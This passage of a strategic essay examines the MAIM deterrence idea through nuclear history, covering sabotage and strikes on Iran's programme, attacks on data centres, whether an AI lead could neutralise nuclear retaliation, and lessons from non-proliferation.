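Software sabotage is closer than an air raid to the lower steps of MAIM's escalation ladder. American and Israeli agencies are widely believed to have written Stuxnet, which made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant spin at damaging speeds while operators' screens showed normal readings. Iran removed about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010.

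Estimates of the delay vary widely. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the Obama administration internally estimated it at 18 months to two years. Sceptics pointed out that Iran's output of enriched uranium kept rising in 2010. Iran had spare centrifuges and knew how to make more. Iran did not go to war, but in 2012 Iranian hackers attacked American banks and Saudi Arabia's state oil company, which many analysts saw as retaliation.

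### Iran since June 2025

On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day. Israel began bombing on 13 June, and the inspectors never went. Over 12 days Israel and the United States destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be working.

Before the strikes, American intelligence agencies estimated that Iran could build a bomb in about three to six months. Afterwards they estimated nine months to a year, according to Reuters' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* (2026), so the strikes added roughly six months to the time Iran would need. A second, longer war began on 28 February 2026 and paused with a truce on 7 April, but in early May the estimate had not changed. American forces had concentrated on other targets, and bombs could reach little of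 what remained of the nuclear programme. The IAEA could not account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for ten bombs if enriched further. It believed that about half was in tunnels under Isfahan.

Officials and experts disagree about how much this matters, partly because they are judging different things. The White House says that the 2025 strikes "obliterated" Iran's facilities. Eric Brewer, who once led American assessments of the programme, points out that, as far as anyone knows, Iran still has all its nuclear material, probably too deep for American bombs to reach. Both may be right, since one is talking about facilities and the other about material. David Albright, a former inspector, thinks that Israel's killing of leading scientists has made it less certain that an Iranian bomb would work. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, argues that the loss of Iran's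 air defences makes the country easier to attack again if it rushes to build a bomb.

The estimate of nine months to a year starts from a decision to build a bomb. By late November 2026, 17 months had passed since the first strikes and Iran had no bomb that outsiders knew of. Further attacks may have slowed it, but damaged machinery is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Iran may be holding back because it fears more attacks, which would support MAIM. Or it may never have decided to build a bomb, in which case there was less to deter. American agencies and the IAEA think it stopped developing a warhead in 2003, while Israel says it secretly kept key parts of the work.

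Force has not produced a settlement either. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) describes a June memorandum under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, but by late July the United States was bombing again. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026) reported that American analysts did not expect the strikes to make Iran more flexible. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) described a new report in September that raised concerns about another nuclear site, Pickaxe Mountain, which Donald Trump had repeatedly threatened to strike. Salem's *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (2026) reported that the two governments were negotiating again in November, and that Trump called renewed attacks "highly unlikely" if Iran made progress.

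Meanwhile, inspectors can no longer monitor much of the programme. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential IAEA report of 13 November. Iran had still not let inspectors back into any of the sites bombed in June 2025, and the IAEA did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that threats of sabotage will lead rival states to accept inspection, but the attacks on Iran led it to restrict inspection.

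### Early strikes and late ones

States carried out 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. The peacetime attacks seem to have delayed the target's programme, but only modestly. Wartime attacks were less effective because the attackers missed or did not know where the important sites were. The successful attacks came well before the target was close to a bomb, when an attack is hardest to justify legally.

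Braut-Hegghammer's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011) suggests that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the programme is. A country that has barely started may decide that rebuilding costs too much, and may not find a foreign supplier willing to help. A country that can already produce its own nuclear material rebuilds faster, has officials and scientists with a stake in the programme, and has a new reason to want a deterrent. Braut-Hegghammer warned that an attack on Iran might therefore speed up its programme. Iran has not visibly rushed for a bomb, but the warning that attacks drive programmes underground and out of sight has held up well.

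This is a problem for MAIM. Its main red line is fully automated AI research, which only a very advanced developer could reach. By then the developer would have years of experience, a large staff and strong political backing, like the countries that recovered fastest from attacks on their nuclear programmes. Striking earlier might work better, but it would mean sabotaging the ordinary research that MAIM's defenders want rivals to tolerate.

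### When states decide to attack

Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, examined what leads states to attack nuclear programmes. They collected the cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state struck another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so, then tested which conditions made this more likely. Violent conflict between the two states was an important one. Its estimated coefficient is 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006, so the direction of the effect is fairly secure but its size is not. The paper's entry in FORRT's online register of replications records that Fox and colleagues got the same result in 2020 from the original data and code. This rules out a calculation error but does not test the choice of cases.

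In the 2009 working paper, Fuhrmann and Kreps concluded that neither the prospect of retaliation nor international condemnation deterred attackers. States attacked when they thought the other country might use nuclear weapons or become more aggressive. This could encourage MAIM's defenders, who expect states to fear a rival's superintelligence more than the rival's response. But the published study covers only targets without nuclear weapons. It also includes plans that governments dropped, so it may be better at explaining why governments consider attacking than why they decide against it.

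Fuhrmann's separate survey of the cases found that every strike on a state without nuclear weapons had hit a non-democracy, although several democracies had considered or built the bomb. Chinese sabotage of an American AI project, the case Oscar Delaney's forecast is based on, would break that pattern.

### Attacks that governments considered and dropped

The decisions not to attack are at least as relevant to the United States and China as the raids themselves.

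| Possible attacker | Target | When | Did the target have nuclear weapons? | Why no attack followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Soviet Union | 1950s | Yes | Presidents rejected preventive war |
| United States | China | 1963–64 | Not until October 1964 | Military costs, and no Soviet help |
| Egypt | Israel | 1967 | Possibly one or two crude devices | Israel destroyed Egypt's air force first |
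| Soviet Union | China | 1969 | Yes, a few | American disapproval, then border talks |
| Soviet Union | South Africa | 1970s | No | The United States would not help |
| India | Pakistan | 1982–87 | Not yet | Fear of condemnation and war |
| United States | North Korea | 1994 | Perhaps plutonium for one or two | Military costs, then a negotiated freeze |

While the United States was the only country with the bomb, it had little idea where the important Soviet nuclear sites were. After the first Soviet test, some Americans wanted to strike before the Soviet arsenal grew. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly called for a war to compel peace, and the Truman administration disowned the speech. In the mid-1950s, Eisenhower's official policy ruled out preventive war.

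John F. Kennedy seriously considered attacking China's nuclear programme. His administration's options included tactical nuclear weapons and sabotage by agents from Taiwan. American diplomats sounded out Moscow in the summer of 1963 but won no support. Lyndon Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack in September 1964, and China tested its first bomb the following month. Less than eight years later, Richard Nixon visited Beijing. Kennedy's fears now look exaggerated, and fears of a rival's superintelligence may prove exaggerated too. Hendrycks and Khoja would answer that a few Chinese bombs could never have given China control over the United States, whereas sole possession of superintelligence might give a state that kind of power.

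So far, states have carried out preventive attacks only on countries that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Countries with nuclear weapons have come under other kinds of attack. Iraq fired Scud missiles at Dimona, Israel's main nuclear site, in 1991, and missed. Iran struck the town of Dimona in 2026 in what its state television called retaliation for an attack on Natanz. In June 2025 Ukraine used drones to destroy Russian bombers of types that can carry nuclear weapons. Neither Israel nor Russia responded with nuclear weapons. But all three attacks took place during wars, and none was an attempt to stop a country from acquiring the bomb.

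The pattern is also partly true by definition, because a preventive attack on a bomb programme happens before the target has a bomb to retaliate with. But either the United States or China could respond to an attack on an AI project with nuclear weapons, which both have had for decades. The closest cases are the American debates of the 1950s and the Soviet plans of 1969, and both times the stronger side held back. India also held back from attacking a neighbour that had not finished a bomb, so a nuclear arsenal is not the only thing that restrains an attacker.

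Covert sabotage has a better precedent. The New York Times reported in 2017 that the United States had spent three years trying to disrupt North Korea's missile tests by cyber and electronic means. North Korea, which already had nuclear weapons, did not go to war over the sabotage, but it still managed to test its first intercontinental missile that July. The historical record makes it fairly plausible that the United States and China would secretly tamper with each other's AI projects, and much less plausible that they would openly strike each other's territory.

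### Data centres as targets

In early March 2026, Iranian drones hit several data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. This was the first real test of what happens when a state bombs large commercial data centres. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and cited Amazon's support for the American military as their reason. AWS described structural damage, lost power and further damage from the water used to fight fires.

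Six months later, AWS said it could not recover data that customers had stored only in one of its three UAE zones, which are separate groups of data centres. Its Bahrain region was effectively offline. But most customers had resumed work in other regions by restoring backups or copying out the data they could still reach.

These strikes were meant to punish a company that Iran saw as helping its enemy, not to stop an AI project. The United States and Iran were already at war, so nobody can tell from this case how Washington would respond to a peacetime attack on a data centre. But drones put large commercial sites out of action for more than six months, which supports the claim behind MAIM that such buildings are vulnerable.

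Destroying a building may still not set an AI project back very far. A model with two trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up four terabytes, which fits on a single large disk. The saved state of an unfinished training run is several times bigger but easy to copy to another site. A developer that kept good copies elsewhere would lose little finished work even if an attacker destroyed every chip in the building.

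The developer would lose computing time instead. If it had five equal sites and one were out of action for a year, it would lose a fifth of that year's computing, or about ten weeks' worth. It could protect its most important training run by taking chips from customers or less urgent research. If all its chips were in one place, it would lose the whole year unless it could rent replacements, which would be hard while chips are scarce. An attacker could prolong the damage by cutting off the supply of new chips, but China could hardly do that to American companies without blockading or attacking Taiwan, where most of the best chips are made.

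Short delays could matter more in AI than they did in Iraq or Iran. A six-month delay would remove most of the eight-month American lead that Mallaby estimated. But the attacker would have to slow every leading developer. Israel needed to destroy only one reactor in Iraq and one in Syria, while the United States has a dozen or more developers of frontier models.

The same data centres may also serve banks, hospitals and shops. Osirak was officially a civilian reactor too, but nobody depended on it for electricity. A strike on a shared data centre would interrupt services people were using, quite possibly in countries outside the conflict. That makes an attack harder to justify, although shared use can give the attacker an excuse, as Amazon's military work did for Iran. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions gives nuclear power stations special protection from attack, while data centres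 have only the general protection of civilian property, which they can lose if they make an effective contribution to military action. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the UAE is considering putting data centres underground, as Iran did with some of its centrifuges.

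## Whether an AI lead could cancel nuclear retaliation

MAIM's defenders accept the danger of attacks on data centres because they think losing the race would be worse. *Superintelligence Strategy* compares a country with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. But Russia and China could destroy America's cities within hours, a threat the Aztecs never posed to Spain. A lead in AI is decisive against a nuclear power only if the leading country can use it to prevent or survive retaliation.

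Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, think that whether nuclear deterrence survives matters more than who wins the AI race. If deterrence holds, the loser can still protect its own territory, though it may lose proxy wars and much of its influence abroad. If deterrence fails, the winner could annex other countries or demand tribute from them. They cite a prediction by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that superintelligent AI will find a rival's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones, but they are unsure whether he is right.

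Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani doubt that an AI lead could cancel nuclear retaliation. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, they described three ways to prevent it: destroy the weapons before anyone can launch them, cut the communications that carry the launch order, or shoot down the missiles in flight. They expect AI to help with all three, but probably not enough to prevent retaliation.

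### How good a first strike has to be

Suppose an attacker strikes 50 weapons and destroys each with probability k, independently of the others. Then

chance that no weapon survives = k⁵⁰

If k is 95%, an average of 2.5 weapons survive, and the chance that none survives is about 8%. If k is 99%, that chance rises to about 61%, which still leaves the attacker with a roughly two in five risk of retaliation. To be 95% sure of escaping retaliation, the attacker would need a k of 99.9%.

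Retaliation becomes less certain if one event can disable every weapon at once. Suppose there is also a 20% chance that a cyberattack stops the launch order from reaching any of the 50 weapons. The average number of usable weapons falls only from 2.5 to 2, but the chance of no retaliation rises from 8% to 26%. Keeping many warheads in one place has a similar effect, because they survive or are destroyed together.

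| Retaliatory force | Chance of destroying each target | Average usable warheads left | Chance that none is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 separate weapons | 95% | 2.5 | 8% |
| 50 separate weapons | 99% | 0.5 | 61% |
| 50 separate weapons | 99.9% | 0.05 | 95% |
| 50 separate weapons, with a 20% chance of losing command | 95% | 2 | 26% |
| 50 warheads on five submarines | 95% | 2.5 | 77% |

The attack can also fail because of a single problem that affects every shot, and the attacker cannot rehearse the strike to check for one. Suppose the attacker normally has a 99% chance of destroying each of 50 weapons, but there is a 20% chance that the defender has found a way to fool the attacker's tracking system, which would cut the chance of destroying each weapon to 50%. The chance that no weapon survives then drops from 61% to about 48%, and if the deception works, about 25 weapons survive.

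Strategists disagree about whether an attacker needs to be this thorough. Most academics think a strike that destroyed 90% of Russia's weapons would be pointless, because the remaining 10% could still devastate the United States. American governments have long held that losing two cities is very different from losing 20, a view called damage limitation. Winter-Levy considers this a political question that no technology can settle. The answer probably also depends on timing. In peacetime, a government that doesn't strike loses no cities, but one that is sure an attack is coming may accept losing two to avoid losing 20.

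### Finding submarines

Missile submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, so searchers rely mostly on sound, and modern submarines are so quiet that a British one and a French one collided in the Atlantic in 2009. At its best, the American network of seabed listening arrays could locate a submarine only to within about 97 kilometres, according to Finabel (2026), a European military research centre. Patrol aircraft then had to search an area nearly as large as Belgium.

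AI could help find submarines by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites, and by controlling fleets of underwater drones. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) proposes dense constellations of radar and laser satellites. Radar can sometimes detect a moving submarine's surface wake, and lasers might detect a submarine down to 200 metres in clear weather. Drones would then follow whatever the satellites found.

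Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, works out how long a search with today's methods would take. Ten American attack submarines hunt five Chinese or Russian missile submarines, each of which patrols its own 600,000 square kilometres. Two hunters search each area at 10 kilometres an hour and detect anything within 10 kilometres. Together they cover 400 square kilometres an hour, so they would need about 63 days to search the whole area. That would be enough if the target stayed still. But it moves, and may enter water that the hunters have already searched, so the chance of finding it within t days is roughly

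1 − e^(−t/63)

After 180 days, the hunters have about a 95% chance of finding any one submarine and a 77% chance of finding all five. After 60 days, the chance of finding all five is only about 10%. These figures overstate the hunters' chances, because they assume that the hunters know the patrol areas, have no false alarms and meet no resistance. If AI doubled the hunters' detection range, the chance of finding all five in 60 days would rise to about 45%, a large improvement but still too low to rely on when starting a nuclear war. American missile submarines would be even harder to find, because their patrol areas are about ten times as large.

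Doubling the range would also be difficult. A more sensitive detector picks up fainter submarines but also mistakes more background noise for submarines, and searching the ocean means judging thousands or millions of signals an hour. Better software cannot recover information that the sensors did not collect, and Stefanick notes that above a certain density of false alarms, tracking software can lose its targets even with unlimited computing power.

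*Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (Sanchez, 2026) examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without emitting sound, would improve submarine detection. Sanchez expects the improvement to be gradual and considers a threat to missile submarines in the coming decades highly unlikely. Warmer seas may even make submarines harder to detect. In simulations in *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024), detection ranges shrank in most of the areas studied in the North Atlantic and western Pacific.

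*Transparent Oceans?* (Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, 2020) is more pessimistic, warning that it may become impossible to keep missile submarines hidden. Chinese articles described by Asia Times claim that a network of sensors could cut an enemy submarine's chance of survival to 5%. Even if that were true everywhere, with ten American missile submarines at sea there would be a 40% chance that at least one survived. China's sensors are also mostly in waters near China, where American missile submarines don't need to go.

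The hiding side has cheap countermeasures. It can play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers, or fill its own coastal waters with sensors that detect the hunters. If a missile submarine's crew suspects that someone is following them, they can lead the pursuer past those sensors. Stefanick thinks AI may help the hiders more than the hunters, because the hiders can continuously collect data on their home waters and train their software on it. He expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years, although his forecast doesn't cover the possibility that AI could compress decades of military research into one or two years.

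### Tracking mobile launchers

Truck-mounted missiles look easier for AI to find. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, which provides pictures for training image-recognition software. Before the recent advances in AI, Paul Bracken's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2020) described the growing ability of major powers to destroy such launchers.

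An attacker that finds a mobile launcher may still miss it, because the launcher can drive away while the missile is in flight. Suppose that a launcher travels at 60 kilometres an hour and a warhead destroys any launcher within three kilometres. If the missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, the launcher could be anywhere within 30 kilometres, and the attacker would need about 100 warheads to cover that circle. Pimpale points out that missiles fired from submarines on a low path could travel 2,000 kilometres in 10 minutes, which would reduce the number to about 11. If satellites could follow the launcher continuously and correct the missile's aim in flight, one or two might be enough. The real numbers would be lower, since launchers mostly keep to roads, but the attacker would have to target every launcher at once.

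AI would therefore help an attacker most by tracking launchers continuously, but defenders can interrupt that tracking fairly cheaply. They can cover stretches of road with netting, build decoys, move under cloud and hide in tunnels. Driving twice as fast would quadruple the number of warheads the attacker needs in this example. In a crisis, defenders could also shoot down satellites, though an opponent might take that as the start of a war. Winter-Levy stresses that many of these measures don't require AI as good as the attacker's. However, each measure has to work against sensors whose abilities the defender may not know.

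### Shooting down the survivors

With a good enough missile defence, an attacker would not need a perfect first strike. If five missiles survived and interceptors had a 90% chance of stopping each one, there would be a 59% chance that none got through. But a defence has less than half an hour to detect the missiles, tell warheads from decoys and hit objects moving at about 20 times the speed of sound. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

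AI could improve missile defence by predicting trajectories faster, helping to design lighter interceptors and getting better at recognising decoys. Recognising decoys would require reliable data about them, and Russia and China could make that data misleading by changing how their decoys behave in tests. They could also build more decoys, attack the defence system or avoid it. Russia, for example, is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could carry a warhead to a port.

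Pimpale's case for worrying centres on cost. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the attacker cannot afford to defend itself against the missiles that survive its attack. AI could make interceptors cheaper than missiles by doing most of the design, testing and paperwork. Pimpale imagines an interceptor that costs $100,000 while the rival, without advanced AI, still pays $1 million for each missile. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit could then shoot down the surviving missiles.

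This example requires a hundredfold fall in cost, whereas Pimpale forecasts a fall of about tenfold by the mid-2030s. A tenfold fall would only make the two weapons equally expensive, and the side with interceptors would still have to deal with decoys. Pimpale's evidence also doesn't quite support a tenfold fall. At the two launch companies he examines, research and overheads make up roughly half to 70% of spending, so eliminating both would cut costs by a factor of between two and about three. The rest would have to come from parts and manufacturing. Pimpale gives reasons to expect savings there too. For example, a device that satellites use to find their orientation can cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of hardware. It is plausible that costs will fall, but the rest of the argument depends on how far they fall, which is uncertain.

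### Cutting the chain of command

The shared failure that changes the survival calculation is most likely to occur in nuclear command. To retaliate, a government needs to detect an attack, reach a decision and send the order to its forces. Lalwani says the United States uses more than 150 systems to do this, including satellites, radars and flying command posts. AI could find software flaws in them faster than people can. AISI's tests showed that current models are already good at breaking into ordinary company networks, so AI has advanced further in cyberattack than in other ways of preventing retaliation.

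The military networks are better protected. Some are not connected to any outside network, and Delaney thinks governments could isolate their command systems well enough to prevent a disabling cyberattack. Goldstein and Salib add that the weapons themselves use old, simple technology that nobody can hack directly. Some bunkers are 700 metres underground and might survive even a direct nuclear hit. The attacker would also have to keep its network access secret for months or years, and it could only test its malware on a copy built from incomplete information.

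Even a successful attack might only delay retaliation. British missile submarines carry a letter from the prime minister with instructions in case a nuclear strike has destroyed the government, so a captain may be able to retaliate without a new order. Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a Soviet system that passes launch authority to lower commanders if the leadership stops responding. Winter-Levy thinks the most plausible use of a cyberattack is to gain time for attacks on submarines and launchers. Nobody can say how much time it would gain, and he and Lalwani are least certain about this way of preventing retaliation.

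States can also use AI to defend their nuclear command networks. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) says that nuclear operations are a low priority in the Pentagon's adoption of AI, although work continues on using it to protect these networks. But if the leading state's AI finds flaws much faster than its rival's AI can repair them, even a temporary advantage could last long enough for an attack.

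### Windows of vulnerability

Winter-Levy and Lalwani's optimism depends on defenders having time to respond. If one side turns better AI into a military advantage faster than the other can adapt, it may for a time be able to destroy most or all of its rival's nuclear weapons.

From the 1960s to the 1980s, the United States could often follow Soviet missile submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. Stefanick quotes an American admiral who recalled that the navy "could do a body count and know exactly where they were". Even then, the United States never had a reliable way to destroy all Soviet weapons at once, because it would also have had to destroy the missiles on land.

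*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that military technology has advanced slowly enough in the past for rivals to protect their weapons, but that AI-driven research would advance it too quickly for them to do so. If the United States had possessed a full force of intercontinental missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers, it would have been strongly tempted to attack. A superintelligence that put one country decades ahead in military technology might create the same temptation.

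Winter-Levy replies that armies take time to test new technology and change their plans, however fast research goes. The country leading in AI would also have to build the satellites, drones and interceptors, and rivals would see them. This argument is persuasive for submarines and missile defence, but much less so for cyberattack and the analysis of existing intelligence. A country that suddenly became much better at interpreting the satellite pictures it already had might locate every launcher before anyone else noticed a change.

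Iskander Rehman, who helped write RAND's early critique of MAIM, takes a position between the two camps in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute. He expects superintelligent AI to speed up, but not end, the contest between hiding weapons and finding them. The same AI that examines satellite images could insert false ones into a rival's feed, and underwater drones could imitate missile submarines. Any lead might be brief and hard to recognise at the time. Rehman thinks this uncertainty could discourage a first strike, because no attacker would be sure of its information, but could also lead to an arms race and more aggressive spying.

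Winter-Levy and Lalwani have the stronger argument if the leader is a year or two ahead and AI improves steadily. But new weapons could still arrive faster than anyone could counter them, as Hendrycks and his co-authors fear. Nobody can predict what a superintelligence would invent. To disarm a major nuclear power, though, its inventions would have to work against several kinds of weapon almost simultaneously, the first time anyone used them together, and a president would have to stake the country on their success.

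Hendrycks and his co-authors could answer that the leading country might not need to defeat nuclear weapons if it became rich and capable enough to dominate by other means. Winter-Levy offers North Korea as a counterexample. The United States and South Korea together have an economy about 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet they cannot force it to give way on matters it cares about. Superintelligence would give a country more than wealth, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but it suggests that a nuclear state can resist a great deal of pressure.

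### When a state fears for its deterrent

A state that believes, even mistakenly, that it will soon be unable to retaliate may act on that belief. Its simplest response is to build more weapons. If each weapon has a 95% chance of being destroyed, expanding the arsenal from 50 weapons to 100 reduces the chance that none survives from 8% to 0.6%. The rival may see the extra weapons as a threat and build more of its own. Arms Control Today reports that the United States, Russia and China are already upgrading their arsenals to close what they see as gaps in deterrence. Pimpale warns that building more may also eventually fail, if the leader can counter each new weapon for less than the weapon costs.

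A faster and cheaper response is to loosen the rules for launching. A government can prepare to fire as soon as its sensors report an attack, give more officers authority to launch, or build a "dead hand" that launches automatically if nobody stops it. Each of these measures protects against a disarming strike but makes a mistaken launch more likely. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that the less confident a state is that it could retaliate, the greater the risks it is likely to accept in using AI to automate its nuclear forces.

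The frightened state may also strike early, either with sabotage of the kind MAIM envisages or with the weapons it expects to lose. Ellsberg's critical risk shows why both sides have reason to worry. In the earlier example, a state whose enemy had missile submarines could wait until it thought an attack 90% likely. If better AI lets the leader destroy most of its rival's weapons, striking first exposes it to much less retaliation, and its critical risk might fall to 20%. The rival can make the same calculation, so it knows the leader would now attack on much weaker evidence.

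Claims about AI can have these effects before the technology exists. Rehman and Lalwani therefore advise governments not to boast that AI will give them a wonder weapon. MAIM's supporters face a similar problem, because the more they persuade Beijing that American superintelligence would cancel China's deterrent, the more reason China has to expand its arsenal as well as threaten data centres.

### What the American monopoly achieved

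The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, so no other country could retaliate against it with nuclear weapons. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, hoped this would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with in talks on post-war Europe. At their meeting in London in September 1945, the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, joked about whether Byrnes had a bomb in his pocket, and conceded little. The Soviet Union later rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy and tightened its hold on Eastern Europe. In 1948 it supported a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia and blockaded West Berlin.

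The American nuclear monopoly was weaker in practice than it looked. The United States had only nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948, and few aircraft that could carry them. In May 1949 a committee of American officers concluded that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities might kill 2.7 million people, but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. The Soviet army could meanwhile have overrun much of Western Europe. Winter-Levy adds that American leaders did not think the public would tolerate a surprise nuclear attack, and that they did not want to start another war or be seen as the aggressor.

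The American nuclear monopoly may have made Stalin more careful over Berlin, where Soviet forces did not shoot down the aircraft that supplied the city. But it also gave him a reason to build his own bomb quickly. Within two weeks of the bombing of Hiroshima, he had put his security chief, Lavrenti Beria, in charge of a crash programme to do so.

A monopoly on superintelligence might be more useful than the American monopoly on atomic bombs was. Atomic bombs could destroy cities, but they could not find Soviet laboratories, manufacture more bombers or slow Soviet research. A superintelligence might help with all three. It might also find ways to coerce a rival while killing far fewer people, which would remove some of the reluctance that held Truman back. Pimpale argues that nuclear strikes could also become less deadly, because more accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads. He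 estimates that a disarming strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions.

On the other hand, the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons until 1949, while any country that won the race to superintelligence would face rivals that already had hundreds or thousands. The winner might also be unsure that it had won, because a lead in AI would leave no physical evidence like the dust that American aircraft collected from the first Soviet test. Even with that evidence, Rehman notes, some senior officials in Washington refused to believe that the American monopoly was over.

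## Stopping the spread: fissile material compared with chips and models

The Soviet Union ended the American nuclear monopoly in 1949, and by the end of 1964 Britain, France and China had also tested bombs. John F. Kennedy warned in 1963 that as many as 25 countries might have them during the 1970s. In 2026 nine do: those five, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Proliferation, the spread of a dangerous capability to more states or to non-state groups, has been much slower than Kennedy feared. People who want to keep dangerous AI from spreading therefore often look to nuclear history for methods.

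### Why so few countries have the bomb

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Uranium ore is fairly common, but only 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind a bomb needs. Concentrating it takes thousands of centrifuges. Making plutonium requires a reactor and a chemical plant to extract it from the spent fuel. The Manhattan Project spent more than 80% of its money on producing these materials and about 4% on Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs.

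Designing a nuclear weapon is easier than obtaining the fissile material for it. In 1964 an American weapons laboratory hired newly qualified physicists with no weapons experience and asked them to design a bomb from published sources. Within three years they had a design that experts thought would probably work. Keeping designs secret would not have been enough to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, so governments concentrated on controlling fissile material.

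The IAEA tracks fissile material in "significant quantities". One significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a state might make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacturing: 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 contained in highly enriched uranium. Iran's 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60% contain 264 kilograms of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities.

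Inspectors compare a plant's records with what they find there:

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 200 and ships 150, it should have 550 left. If inspectors find only 546, the missing 4 kilograms are half of what the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calls a significant quantity, though they may only be stuck in the pipes. Measurement errors matter more at large plants. Japan designed its plant at Rokkasho to extract about 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, so an error of 1% would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. The IAEA therefore also relies on cameras and seals.

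States signed the treaty behind this system, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in 1968, and it came into force in 1970. *Nuclear Boomerang*, published by the Russian think tank RIAC, dates the start of work on the treaty to 1958. APS's *Can Nuclear Proliferation be Stopped?* describes it as a bargain between states that had tested nuclear weapons and states that had not. The first group kept its weapons and promised to negotiate towards disarmament. The second group renounced the bomb and accepted inspection in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

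Security guarantees gave some countries a further reason not to build nuclear weapons. West Germany and South Korea could probably have built them, but both had American protection, and the United States threatened to reduce it when South Korea began a secret programme in the 1970s. In 1974 India tested a device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. According to an essay excerpted by Bunk, a history website, both superpowers then put more pressure on their allies. Exporting countries also drew up a "trigger list" of goods they would sell only under IAEA inspection.

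Nobody can say how much each of these measures contributed, and some countries never wanted a bomb. But a country that did want one usually had to spend years getting fissile material, which gave others time to threaten it or offer it incentives to stop.

### The plan that failed in 1946

The United States first proposed a far more ambitious plan. In June 1946 its representative, Bernard Baruch, asked the United Nations to create an international authority that would control uranium and run all dangerous nuclear activities itself. The authority would punish violators, and no country could veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was working.

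The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first. Under Baruch's plan, Soviet scientists would have had to stop work while the United States still had both the weapons and the knowledge of how to make them. If the agreement then collapsed, only the United States could have rearmed quickly. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues, in a 2025 RAND study, concluded that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Other historians also blame the plan's failure on the onset of the Cold War, worries about sovereignty, excessive secrecy and manoeuvring in Washington.

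Boudreaux and colleagues attribute the later success of the NPT to mutual vulnerability. Once each superpower could destroy the other, neither could hope to regain a monopoly, and both had an interest in keeping the number of nuclear powers small. They doubt that a similar agreement on AI is likely until the major powers share an understanding of what stability in AI would mean.

The timing fits their argument, but the Baruch Plan and the NPT also had different terms. Baruch's plan would have stopped the Soviet bomb programme, while the NPT let both superpowers keep every weapon they had and mainly restricted third countries. The Soviet Union particularly wanted to keep the bomb from West Germany. The superpowers might have signed such a treaty even if one of them had been less vulnerable. With only one successful case, nobody can tell whether their vulnerability or the treaty's terms led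 them to sign.

If the United States and China can agree only when each is vulnerable to the other, they may have to wait until each can do unbearable harm with AI. If they need only a shared interest in restricting others, they could start now with criminals and terrorists. In *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, 谢 and 黄 (2026) report for the state news agency Xinhua that China's commerce ministry has said it wants to keep certain AI hacking methods from non-state groups. The ministry also called for countries to work together against the spread of dangerous AI and loss of control. Distrust need not prevent this, since the United States and the Soviet Union also distrusted each other when they signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. However, the Quincy Institute, an American think tank, finds that great-power cooperation against nuclear proliferation has collapsed in recent years.

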